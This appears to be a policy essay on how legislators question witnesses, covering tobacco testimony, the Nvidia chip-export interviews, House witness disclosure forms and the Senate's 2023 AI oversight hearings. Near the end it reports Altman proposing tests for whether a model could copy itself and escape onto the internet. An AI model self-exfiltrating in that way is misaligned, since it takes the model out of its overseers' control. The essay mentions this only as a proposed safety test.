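Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's vice president for research until the company fired him in March 1993, could explain what such documents meant. In a deposition in November 1995, he testified that the company used ammonia compounds to boost nicotine's effect and had developed a genetically engineered tobacco, Y-1, with twice the usual nicotine. He also said that Sandefur, his former boss, had lied to Congress about addiction. Brown & Williamson sued him over his disclosures, and its lawyers could have told a jury that he held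 a grudge. His account of Y-1 mattered more to investigators because they could check it without having to trust him.

FDA officials had already done so. Wigand had met them secretly and told them where to look for the patent. Ten investigators then visited the company and, without revealing what they knew, asked whether it had done any genetic engineering of tobacco. Company officials first said no, then corrected themselves and said they had funded some university research but had not done the work themselves. Unlike Wyden, the investigators had asked whether something had happened, and they had evidence to check the answer against.

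Prosecutors likewise turned from investigating perjury to investigating false statements and conspiracy, and about a dozen company employees received subpoenas to testify to a grand jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. The firm that had engineered Y-1 pleaded guilty to a minor charge and cooperated. Bergman and Zill quote an investigator who said that more informants had come from the Mafia than from the tobacco companies.

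On 22 September 1999 the Justice Department closed the criminal investigation without indictments and filed a civil fraud suit. According to *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden* (1999), the government used internal documents to allege that the companies' chief executives had agreed in 1954 on a long-term public relations campaign. Civil suits have a lower standard of proof than criminal cases, and a federal judge eventually found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Oncology News International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that an earlier appeals ruling severely limited the penalties she could impose.

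The hearing still put seven companies' positions on the record, under oath and on television, so anyone could later compare them with the files. Meehan's memo started the criminal inquiry. In 1997 Liggett's chief executive contradicted the 1994 testimony as part of a settlement with state governments, and Wyden, by then a senator, called for new hearings, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids*. But the oath alone did not make any of the seven executives say anything that hurt his own company.

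### Three days of questions for Nvidia

In late 2026 two House committees were investigating how advanced Nvidia AI chips had reached China despite US export restrictions. They were especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips, and it denies wrongdoing.

The committees held private transcribed interviews, in this case under oath. On 1 December the chairs and senior minority members of both committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for more than 11 hours, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The next day they questioned Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, for nine hours. On 3 December Huang testified again, this time in public, to the Senate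 Banking Committee.

Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Together, that is about one for every page of the transcript. He had 27 days to prepare, but he did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they had brought in or why the sales had stopped, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

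Some of these answers may have been honest, since the head of a large company will not remember every customer's orders. The count also comes from two chairmen who were urging Congress to pass stricter export controls that month, and it does not separate important questions from trivial ones. But "I do not recall" raises the same difficulty for prosecutors as "I believe". Both are statements about the witness's own mind, so to prove "I do not recall" false, prosecutors need evidence that the witness did remember.

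The committees got further on one point by persisting. In 2025, when he was not under oath, Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The committees asked him many times whether he stood by that. He would not answer directly and pointed to Nvidia's compliance procedures, but he eventually said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he went further in public, telling the Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

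Teter was more forthcoming. He said that Nvidia did not know where all its export-controlled chips were after shipping them abroad, and that it had not told the US government when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Asked whether the company had verified all its shipments of one advanced chip, the H200, to China, he replied, "I don't think we have," according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). None of these answers helped Nvidia. The two chairmen publicly thanked him for his candour but said his answers had left them with more questions.

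### The contradiction between Huang and Teter

Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters on 2 December that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony "builds upon Jensen's extensive testimony yesterday" and reflected the company's commitment to working with the government. The reply, as Paoletto quotes it, does not address Mast's charge.

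The transcripts, published on 4 and 7 December, let outsiders judge the testimony. The clearest conflict is over Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang testified that "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact". Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Teter added that he had told Huang they should stop the sales and that Huang had accepted this. The two accounts cannot both be right, but either man could be misremembering, and it is unclear from the transcripts which one is.

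They also disagreed about who was in charge of export compliance. Huang said it was mainly Teter, but Teter said that several departments shared the work and no single executive was responsible. This conflict is less clear-cut, because a chief executive may loosely regard the top lawyer as responsible for anything legal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that nobody had really been in charge. Nvidia's board had announced on 17 November that it was looking for a chief compliance officer, which fits Teter's account better than Huang's.

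### How separate interviews expose an inconsistency

Investigators of all kinds have long used this method. For a legislative committee, it has five steps, and the Nvidia committees carried out some better than others.

1. **Secure the records.** Committee staff tell the company to keep its documents and get as many as they can before the first interview. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages, so some of the best evidence about what he knew may no longer exist. At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chair, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve everything relevant, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). By then Huang had already spent a day answering questions in the House.

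2. **Choose questions that two people can answer.** "When did you learn that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and who told you?" is a good one, because Huang and Teter were both in a position to know and the answer is a date and a name. "Does Nvidia take compliance seriously?" would have produced two matching answers and no information.

3. **Question the first witness alone, and stay on each point until the answer is definite.** This is the follow-up that Bronston's questioner neglected. Huang first said he did not believe that a former Megaspeed executive had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. Questioners then described one specific situation, and he said he believed that it had happened in Shanghai in 2024, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). When a witness cannot recall something, the questioner can ask who would know. Huang repeatedly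 named Teter.

4. **Question the second witness before that person learns what the first one said.** Here the committees were careless. On the evening of 1 December members briefed the press, and the Foreign Affairs Committee published a summary saying that Huang had named Teter as responsible for compliance. Teter testified the next day. He contradicted Huang anyway, but a lawyer who wanted to match his employer's story would have had a night to prepare.

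5. **Compare the answers, look for documents on the points where they differ, and question the witnesses again.** An email or a dated entry on Nvidia's list of blocked customers might show when Huang learned of the decision. The Senate hearing gave legislators a second chance to question him, but it came before the House had published either transcript.

Five-minute rounds make most of this impossible. Huang's interview lasted at least 11 hours, the equivalent of 132 rounds. The exchange in which he stopped denying that smuggling occurred fills a little under two pages of a 253-page transcript, or about five minutes at the interview's average pace. A member at an ordinary hearing would have needed an entire turn to get that one concession, and would have failed if Huang had used up the time with a long answer. In 1994 the subcommittee also had to cover seven companies in one sitting, and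 its witnesses could hear each other.

The public hearing was useful because voters could watch it. According to NPR, Huang repeated on Thursday much of what he had said in private on Tuesday. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, thanked Scott for holding the hearing in public. Another senator called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, which might produce more separate accounts to compare.

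Private interviews also give the committee's leaders a lot of control over what the public learns first. The chairmen released lists of highlights with both transcripts and chose passages that supported their case. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) dates the decision to block Megaspeed to October 2025 in one sentence and appears to date it to June 2025 in the next. Publishing the full transcript lets others catch such slips. If both parties attend the interview, the minority can also object when the majority quotes a witness unfairly.

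### Would this work on a forecast of AI risk?

Both cases concerned facts and corporate knowledge, such as what a company had put in its cigarettes or when its chief executive learned of a decision. The method works less well on an expert's forecast of AI risk.

Suppose a committee separately interviews two scientists from the same AI lab, and one puts the risk of a serious accident at 4% while the other says 20%. They may simply disagree, as Rathjens and Wohlstetter did about missiles, whereas Huang and Teter were describing a single event, so at least one of them was wrong. Matching estimates would not prove much either, because the scientists could have agreed beforehand to say "about 4%" and would have only that number to remember. A false story about a meeting is harder to coordinate because both people have to give the same date, room and first speaker, and a patient questioner can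 find the detail they forgot to rehearse.

The method works better when a committee compares a scientist's testimony with their earlier messages. If the figures differ, the scientist may have a good explanation, such as a new test result, and a committee with several hours can hear it and check that the test took place. Long questioning can also bring out the assumptions behind a figure, which senators never managed to do with the missile forecasts in 1969.

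Separate interviews can also check what a company says about its own experts. If an executive swears that the safety team considers the risk low, the committee can interview ten members of the team one at a time. If seven put the risk above 10%, the executive's statement was wrong, even if their forecasts are also wrong. The team's beliefs are a fact about the company, much like the beliefs of Brown & Williamson's lawyers about nicotine. The interviews would work only if staff felt safe enough to answer, and they might not if their transcripts could become public within a week, as Huang's and Teter's did.

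A committee can therefore get more out of an expert by asking about things that someone else has seen or written down:

| Question to a scientist at an AI lab | What could contradict the answer |
|---|---|
| Is this model safe? | Very little, because "safe" has no agreed meaning |
| What chance do you give an accident that kills 100 people within five years? | The scientist's own earlier messages and forecasts |
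| Has anyone on your team given you a higher figure? | Separate interviews with the team |
| Which tests did you rely on, and did any point the other way? | The lab's test records |

Questioners would have to stop counting "I don't know" against witnesses who are asked for forecasts, since it may be the most honest answer available. The chairmen counted Huang's "I don't know" answers against him, which was fair enough for questions about his own company's sales. But a scientist who expects staff to count such answers and publish the total will be tempted to sound more certain about a forecast than the evidence allows. Questioners would do better to ask for a range, and then ask what evidence would narrow it.

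## The disclosure form for witnesses in the US House

Legislators can weigh a forecast better if they know who pays the forecaster. In the House of Representatives, witnesses from outside government must disclose some of this information on a form called "Truth in Testimony".

The form grew out of disputes unrelated to AI. In *Truth in Testimony*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Weinstein (1996) wanted witnesses to reveal how much federal money their organisations received, and expected this to embarrass liberal advocacy groups. The House adopted such a rule in 1997. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony*, an interview with the rule's sponsor, Representative John Doolittle, links the rule to an earlier fight over lobbying by taxpayer-funded groups. In 2015 the House added a question about money from foreign governments, after the New York Times reported on their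 donations to Washington think tanks. In 2021 it added one about fiduciary roles, which are positions, such as director or officer, that carry a duty to act in an organisation's interest. The House-wide rule still has no question about money from companies.

### The seven items on the form

Asad Ramzanali signed a recent example, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025), on 2 June 2025 for a hearing of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. The first two items are the witness's name and title, and Ramzanali gave his title as Director of AI and Technology Policy. The third is the organisation the witness represents, for which he wrote "self", as the rule allows.

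In item 4, witnesses state whether they are testifying for a federal, state or local government body. Those who answer yes skip the next two items.

Item 5 requires witnesses to list federal grants and contracts, and contracts or payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing, with the amount and source of each. Ramzanali answered "N/A". Witnesses must list these grants, contracts and payments when they went to an employer only if they represent that employer at the hearing. They do not have to list money from companies, foundations or private donors, whatever the amount.

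The form, the House rule and the committee's rules give different periods for item 5. The form asks for money received since 1 January 2020, almost five and a half years before the hearing. The House rule printed in its instructions covers 36 months. The *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) cover the current calendar year and the two before it, which in June 2025 meant about 29 months. Committees may set stricter requirements than the House but not inconsistent ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A witness who follows the form satisfies all three, because its period is the longest.

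In item 6, witnesses tick yes or no on whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject of the hearing. The form counts directors, officers and advisers as fiduciaries. *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (Shaw, 2021) gives examples of what earlier forms could miss. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, urged Congress to invest in NATO without listing her seat on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for a NATO agency. Robert Work, another former Pentagon official, testified about AI and national security while sitting on the board of Raytheon, a defence company. The committee had not posted his form, so the public could not tell whether he had mentioned his board seat.

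The last item is a CV, which may fill some of the gaps. Item 6 of the Energy and Commerce form has no space to name the organisation, so a member who sees a "yes" there may have to search the CV for the reason.

Committees must post the forms 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and no later than a day afterwards, so the public may learn of a conflict of interest only after the hearing. Journalists who collected the forms found some mislabelled, filed under the wrong witness or updated long after the hearing, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *How we built the database of expert testimony*.

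### What happens if an answer is false

The Energy and Commerce form does not mention a penalty. The House Oversight Committee's version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021) warns witnesses that it is a crime to knowingly give false material information or conceal material information. This is the same false-statement offence that applies to unsworn witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018), the law covers administrative matters in Congress as well as committee investigations and reviews. Under the statute, administrative matters include documents that a rule requires people to submit to Congress, so the law probably covers the form with or without a printed warning.

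But a knowing lie is hard to prove when the witness decides which money is "related" to the hearing.

A literally true answer can also hide the important fact. In 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, an expert on Korea, with secretly acting as an agent of the South Korean government, which she denied. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's form asks witnesses whether they are registered foreign agents, and Terry had answered no three times, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*. Her answer was accurate even if the charges were true, because prosecutors accused her of failing to register. A question about gifts and payments from foreign officials would have been harder to answer truthfully without revealing the relationship.

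The Senate has no equivalent form. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes a duty to submit written testimony at least a day ahead, but no duty to disclose interests. Most Senate committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation. Senators who want to know about a witness's finances have to ask, which is how they heard in 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no equity in the company.

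### What witnesses wrote on their forms

In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined how the question about foreign money worked in practice. Its researchers read the publicly available forms of outside witnesses at three House committees from 2016 to 2018.

At the Foreign Affairs Committee, about 10% of these witnesses had not filed a form, and 77% had filed one that reported no related foreign funding. At Appropriations, about 26% had not filed. Seven witnesses there, or 4%, reported foreign funding, and only three of them gave the required details. About 77% of the witnesses at Armed Services had no form online, though the committee said it had received some forms that it never posted.

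These figures do not show how many witnesses broke the rule, because many presumably had no related foreign money to report. POGO also had a stake in the subject, which it disclosed. One of its directors had worked on the 2015 rule change as a congressional aide.

None of the Atlantic Council's witnesses reported related foreign money on the forms, but its annual report listed more than a dozen foreign governments and government-owned companies as major donors. One was the United Arab Emirates, which gave at least $1 million in 2017. The Emirates had been involved in Syria's civil war, though an expert testifying about terrorism in Syria could reasonably consider the donation unrelated. The Center for Strategic and International Studies disclosed more. Its experts reported relevant foreign funding in six of 21 appearances before the Foreign Affairs Committee, but lumped countries together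 instead of giving an amount for each.

Witnesses who testify in a personal capacity don't have to decide which funding is related to the hearing. The House Rules Committee told some think tanks that an expert invited as an individual need not disclose the institution's funding. A committee spokesman told POGO that this depended on the invitation's wording. The committee staff who write the invitations for a hearing can therefore close this loophole for that hearing without a change to House rules.

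Responsible Statecraft's *Some 80% of Hill 'experts' take $$ from arms makers, foreign interests* examined the Foreign Affairs Committee's witnesses from 2021 to 2024. Of 378 witnesses from outside government, 137 came from think tanks, and 89% of those worked for organisations that accepted money from foreign governments. More than half of this group disclosed none of it. Ninety of the 137 testified in a personal capacity, and one of them wrote her employer's name on the form and then crossed it out. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that often opposes the policies these witnesses recommend. It also counted all foreign money, including money unrelated to the hearing.

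Testifying in a personal capacity has a legitimate purpose. A professor does not speak for a whole university and could hardly list every federal grant it receives. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, found a reasonable compromise. They said their views were their own but also linked to the institution's list of donors, and in six of seven appearances they answered yes to the question about foreign money.

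### A think-tank fellow with shares in an AI company

Suppose an AI company gives a think tank $900,000 a year, three quarters of the cost of the think tank's AI programme. A fellow in the programme owns $200,000 of the company's shares. A House subcommittee invites her, as an individual, to testify on a bill that would require outside safety tests of frontier AI models. She sincerely believes the tests would do little good. The think tank also has a $300,000 federal grant for AI research.

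She could complete the form truthfully like this:

| Item | Her answer | What members would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation represented | Self | That the company pays for most of her programme |
| Testifying for a government body | No | Nothing relevant |
| Federal and foreign-government money | N/A | The company's $900,000, which is private, and the federal $300,000, which went to her employer |
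| Fiduciary role | No | Her $200,000 of shares, because owning shares does not make her a fiduciary |
| CV | Names the think tank | Who funds it |

If the committee had invited her to speak for the think tank, she would have had to list the federal grant, which is probably the money least likely to affect her view of the bill. If she had no shares but sat on the company's unpaid advisory board, she would have had to tick "yes" under item 6. Yet the form does not require her to disclose her $200,000 stake in the company.

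The funding may influence her more than the shares do. If the bill cut the company's share price by 5%, she would lose $10,000, but if the company stopped supporting the programme, she could lose her job. In 2013 Michele Dunne, who ran a Middle East centre at the Atlantic Council, told a Senate committee that the United States should suspend military aid to Egypt. The centre's funder, Bahaa Hariri, disagreed and complained to the council, Responsible Statecraft reports. Within four months she had left her job. The council's president said that such differences with donors were inevitable and that the council defended its experts' independence regardless. The timing doesn't prove that Dunne left because of her testimony, but other fellows would have noticed it.

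Committee staff could look up the think tank's donors, if it publishes them. Only 34% of the think-tank witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 came from organisations that fully disclosed their donors. An earlier review by Responsible Statecraft (2021) put the figure at under 30%.

### Missing affiliations in an AI policy article

Legislators also read what experts publish, and some of it likewise leaves out the experts' ties to companies. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research,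 and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker who knew this might have read the article quite differently.

In October 2024, before that criticism appeared, a note was added to the article saying that several authors had other affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues object that the note still does not name the companies. The note is much like "self" on the House form, because it separates the authors from the companies without identifying the companies.

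The affiliations do not make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues also take a side in the dispute. They think that waiting for strong evidence can prevent governments from ever collecting it. A specialist would probably have recognised several of the five names, but a legislator's aide, who would have needed to know the affiliations more, might not have.

### An experiment in which disclosure made advice worse

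Knowing about the fellow's shares might not help members. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment with jars of coins and found that it could leave listeners worse off.

They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made some of them advisers and the rest guessers. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Guessers read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then estimated its value. Guessers always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the guesser's estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest, they printed the disclosure in large bold type directly below the advice.

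The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* gives these results for the advisers:

| What earned the adviser more | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion | Average gap between the suggestion and the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

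Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Guessers would have had to subtract an extra $4 from the advice to offset this, and Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted biased advice too little. They suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice, while others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

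Warnings may do little because a number is hard to ignore once someone has heard it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the person who suggested it was trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

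*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three later experiments with more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could penalise bad advisers. Sah found the same in medical settings, where the professional norm is to put patients first.

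Cain and Banker, defending Cain's earlier result, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's version, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range. Many gave advice outside that range, and listeners often found out before the next round. Advisers in the coin experiment had a much wider range, so a biased suggestion could pass for an honest mistake.

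AI testimony can resemble either experiment. When a lab scientist who owns shares describes test results, disclosure may encourage the scientist to be careful and the staff to check the records. But disclosure could make the same scientist's forecast of accident risk more biased.

Unlike students who advise strangers for an hour, congressional witnesses may hope to testify again, and opponents will examine what they say. Members of Congress contradict witnesses all the time, so they are less likely to feel what Sah, Loewenstein and Cain call the burden of disclosure, in which people follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would seem like an accusation.

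But the House form gives a much weaker warning than the one in the experiment. It is a separate document that members may never open, so a witness could feel free to exaggerate after disclosing a conflict that the members don't know about. A chair could avoid this by reading the witness's main interests aloud when introducing them.

### Five questions to add

These questions would cover what the fellow's form left out, along with some other common conflicts of interest:

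1. **Shares.** Do you or anyone in your household own shares, options or other stakes worth more than $10,000 in an organisation that this hearing could affect? Name each organisation and give the value as a range.
2. **Private funders.** Which companies, foundations and individuals have given more than $10,000 in the past 36 months to you or to the programme that pays you? Answer even if you are testifying in a personal capacity.
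3. **Promised jobs.** In the past year, have you discussed or accepted future paid work with an organisation that this hearing could affect?
4. **Help with the testimony.** Did anyone outside your own organisation write, edit or pay for any part of your statement? Whom do they work for?
5. **Contracts that restrict speech.** Does a non-disclosure agreement, a non-disparagement agreement or any other contract limit what you can say on this subject? You need not reveal the information it protects.

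The second question asks about the witness's programme, so a professor would not have to account for a whole university. The fellow would have to report her shares under the first question and the company's $900,000 under the second.

Some committees already ask similar questions. The Armed Services Committee asks about money from defence contractors, and a Hudson Institute fellow who testified about military drones disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Foreign Affairs Committee asks whether witnesses are negotiating contracts, grants or payments with foreign governments, a question close to the one about promised jobs.

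Longer forms have drawbacks. Few people want to publish their household's investments, and some donors have legitimate reasons for remaining anonymous, such as fear of harassment. Asking for value ranges instead of exact amounts helps, and House rules already let committees redact statements to protect a witness's privacy or security. A committee could also publish the names of companies and funders but show the amounts only to members and staff. Witnesses also need a confidential way to answer the question about contracts, because some contracts forbid signers to reveal that the contract exists.

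A long disclosure form may harm the recruitment of witnesses more than their privacy. The House normally requires only a week's notice of a hearing, and the Energy and Commerce Committee wants written testimony two working days ahead. An AI company's lawyers can complete a long form in an afternoon, but an academic with a dozen funders and no assistant might decline the invitation, leaving the committee with the company's witness and without an independent one. Staff can reduce this risk by listing the organisations they consider affected, so that witnesses don't have to guess.

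Members may also use the answers to attack the witness instead of examining the testimony. The Investigative Reporting Workshop describes a 2019 hearing at which several legislators argued with Michael Cohen, President Trump's former lawyer, about what belonged on the form.

Witnesses should be able to correct mistakes on their forms. An Atlantic Council fellow told POGO that she had tried to add the council's Turkish funding to her form after a hearing on Turkey, but subcommittee staff considered the change unnecessary and impossible. A resolution described in Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives to require a witness* (2021) would have barred a witness who deliberately left information off the form from testifying to that committee for three years, but the House never adopted it. A ban might deter a think-tank fellow who values invitations to testify, but an AI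 executive who would rather not appear might welcome it.

The answers would be most useful before the committee settles its witness list. An advisory panel can screen its members' interests months before it meets, but a hearing leaves staff only a few days. If staff learned in time that the fellow owned shares in the company, they could still invite her and ask which studies had convinced her that outside tests do little good. They could then send those studies to an expert with no stake in the company and ask for a second opinion at the same hearing.

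## The Senate's Oversight of AI hearings, 2023 to 2024

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. They show that a second opinion helps only if the committee invites someone who can give one and leaves time to hear it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles of regulation, possible legislation, journalism, faked election material and the view from inside the companies, with former employees as witnesses on the last topic.

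### Who testified

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witness list looks unusual compared with the record of Congress as a whole. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted them by the organisation they came from. The table sorts Leach's 21 witnesses into roughly the same groups.

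| Witnesses from | All committee hearings, 1960–2018 | Six AI hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 15% | 52% (11 people) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 33% (7) |
| Federal agencies | 25% | None |
| State and local government | 11% | 5% (1) |
| Labour unions | 2% | None |

Many congressional hearings review the work of government agencies, so officials make up a large share of witnesses. But Blumenthal's subcommittee never called a union to testify in six hearings, even though he said in May 2023 that his "biggest nightmare" about AI was the loss of millions of jobs.

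This may be partly because the May 2023 hearing had no bill before it. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings on a general subject, allowing for differences between committees, issues and periods. Committees called relatively more officials, researchers and companies when there was no bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups when there was one. Their explanation is that a chair who has not yet taken a position wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it.

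Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rose by about two points. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed its own experts, in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their invitations to researchers by at least 24% relative to other committees. Because only two committees were affected, something else that changed in them may explain the drop. Still, the result suggests that a committee needs knowledgeable staff to find witnesses with expertise.

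Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical each witness's testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and evidence. Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. Word counts also don't measure whether a witness is right or candid, and a company scientist who left out every unfavorable result could still score well.

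### Three assumptions, and where they came from

Leach studied which beliefs about AI the witnesses and senators shared. She classified the witnesses by profession and grouped passages of testimony into themes. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect the country's values. She argues that these beliefs made existing harms seem minor and strict regulation seem impossible or un-American.

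At the hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The witnesses from OpenAI and IBM opposed a pause. The third witness, Gary Marcus, had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and he agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic. By Marcus's count about 27,000 people had signed the letter, but no witness at the hearing defended the pause it called for. Two other signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified in July.

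Leach's evidence that the industry gave senators these ideas is weaker. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin's list of AI's benefits to show that senators accepted the companies' claims, but Durbin gave the list in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. She also quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI "genie" was out of the bottle, and notes that Booker used the same image. But Booker used it in May 2023, before Dally testified on 12 September, according to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*. The senators may well have got these ideas from companies through lobbying, private meetings or the press, but the hearings can't establish that.

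The industry also dominated the witness list less than she says. In her table, she classifies eight of the 21 participants as only from the technology industry, three as partly from it, and two as formerly from it, yet she writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Elsewhere she counts ten industry representatives among "sixteen" participants.

She did the coding alone, and the paper does not report a check by a second reader or how often each belief appeared. She was also looking for hidden industry power, so readers need to know how many passages were evidence against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, provided one when he proposed an agency that could take away a company's licence. A second coder who did not know which passages came from company witnesses would make the claim much easier to judge.

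### The question about Altman's worst fear

Three witnesses testified under oath in May 2023, according to *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript. They were Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the field. Thirteen senators questioned them in seven-minute turns.

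Blumenthal first asked Altman about independent testing of AI models. In his second question, he quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested a milder reading, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs. Altman spent his entire answer on employment and predicted that the jobs of the future would be much better. Montgomery then described IBM's training courses.

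By explaining away Altman's own written statement, Blumenthal spared him from having to confirm or withdraw it.

Marcus said, "I don't know if I'm allowed to do this," and then told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was about jobs, and that Altman had never said what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley opened his turn on a different subject. Nobody asked what the harm might be, how likely Altman thought it was, or whether he still believed what he had written.

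Sam Altman revealed more about what worried him when senators asked narrower questions than when they asked about his worst fear. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI to "kill all of us" and to name two or three specific rules. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing system. Altman offered to reply later but, when Ossoff pressed him, named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

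Montgomery's testimony shows how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate AI. "I don't think so," she said, and he interrupted before she could explain. Later Booker asked if she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, alongside existing regulators. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she answered. The next senator, Peter Welch, still counted only two of the three witnesses as supporting an agency. Nobody asked Montgomery to reconcile her two answers, which may be compatible.

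Near the end, Marcus and Altman pointed out that the hearing had spent little time on the dangers of more powerful systems. Blumenthal replied that he knew from private conversations how much Altman cared. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, added that Altman's sincerity was obvious. It may have been, but senators could not compare a sincere manner with Altman's later statements, as they could have compared a probability.

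### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy also asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy replied that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, then ended his turn.

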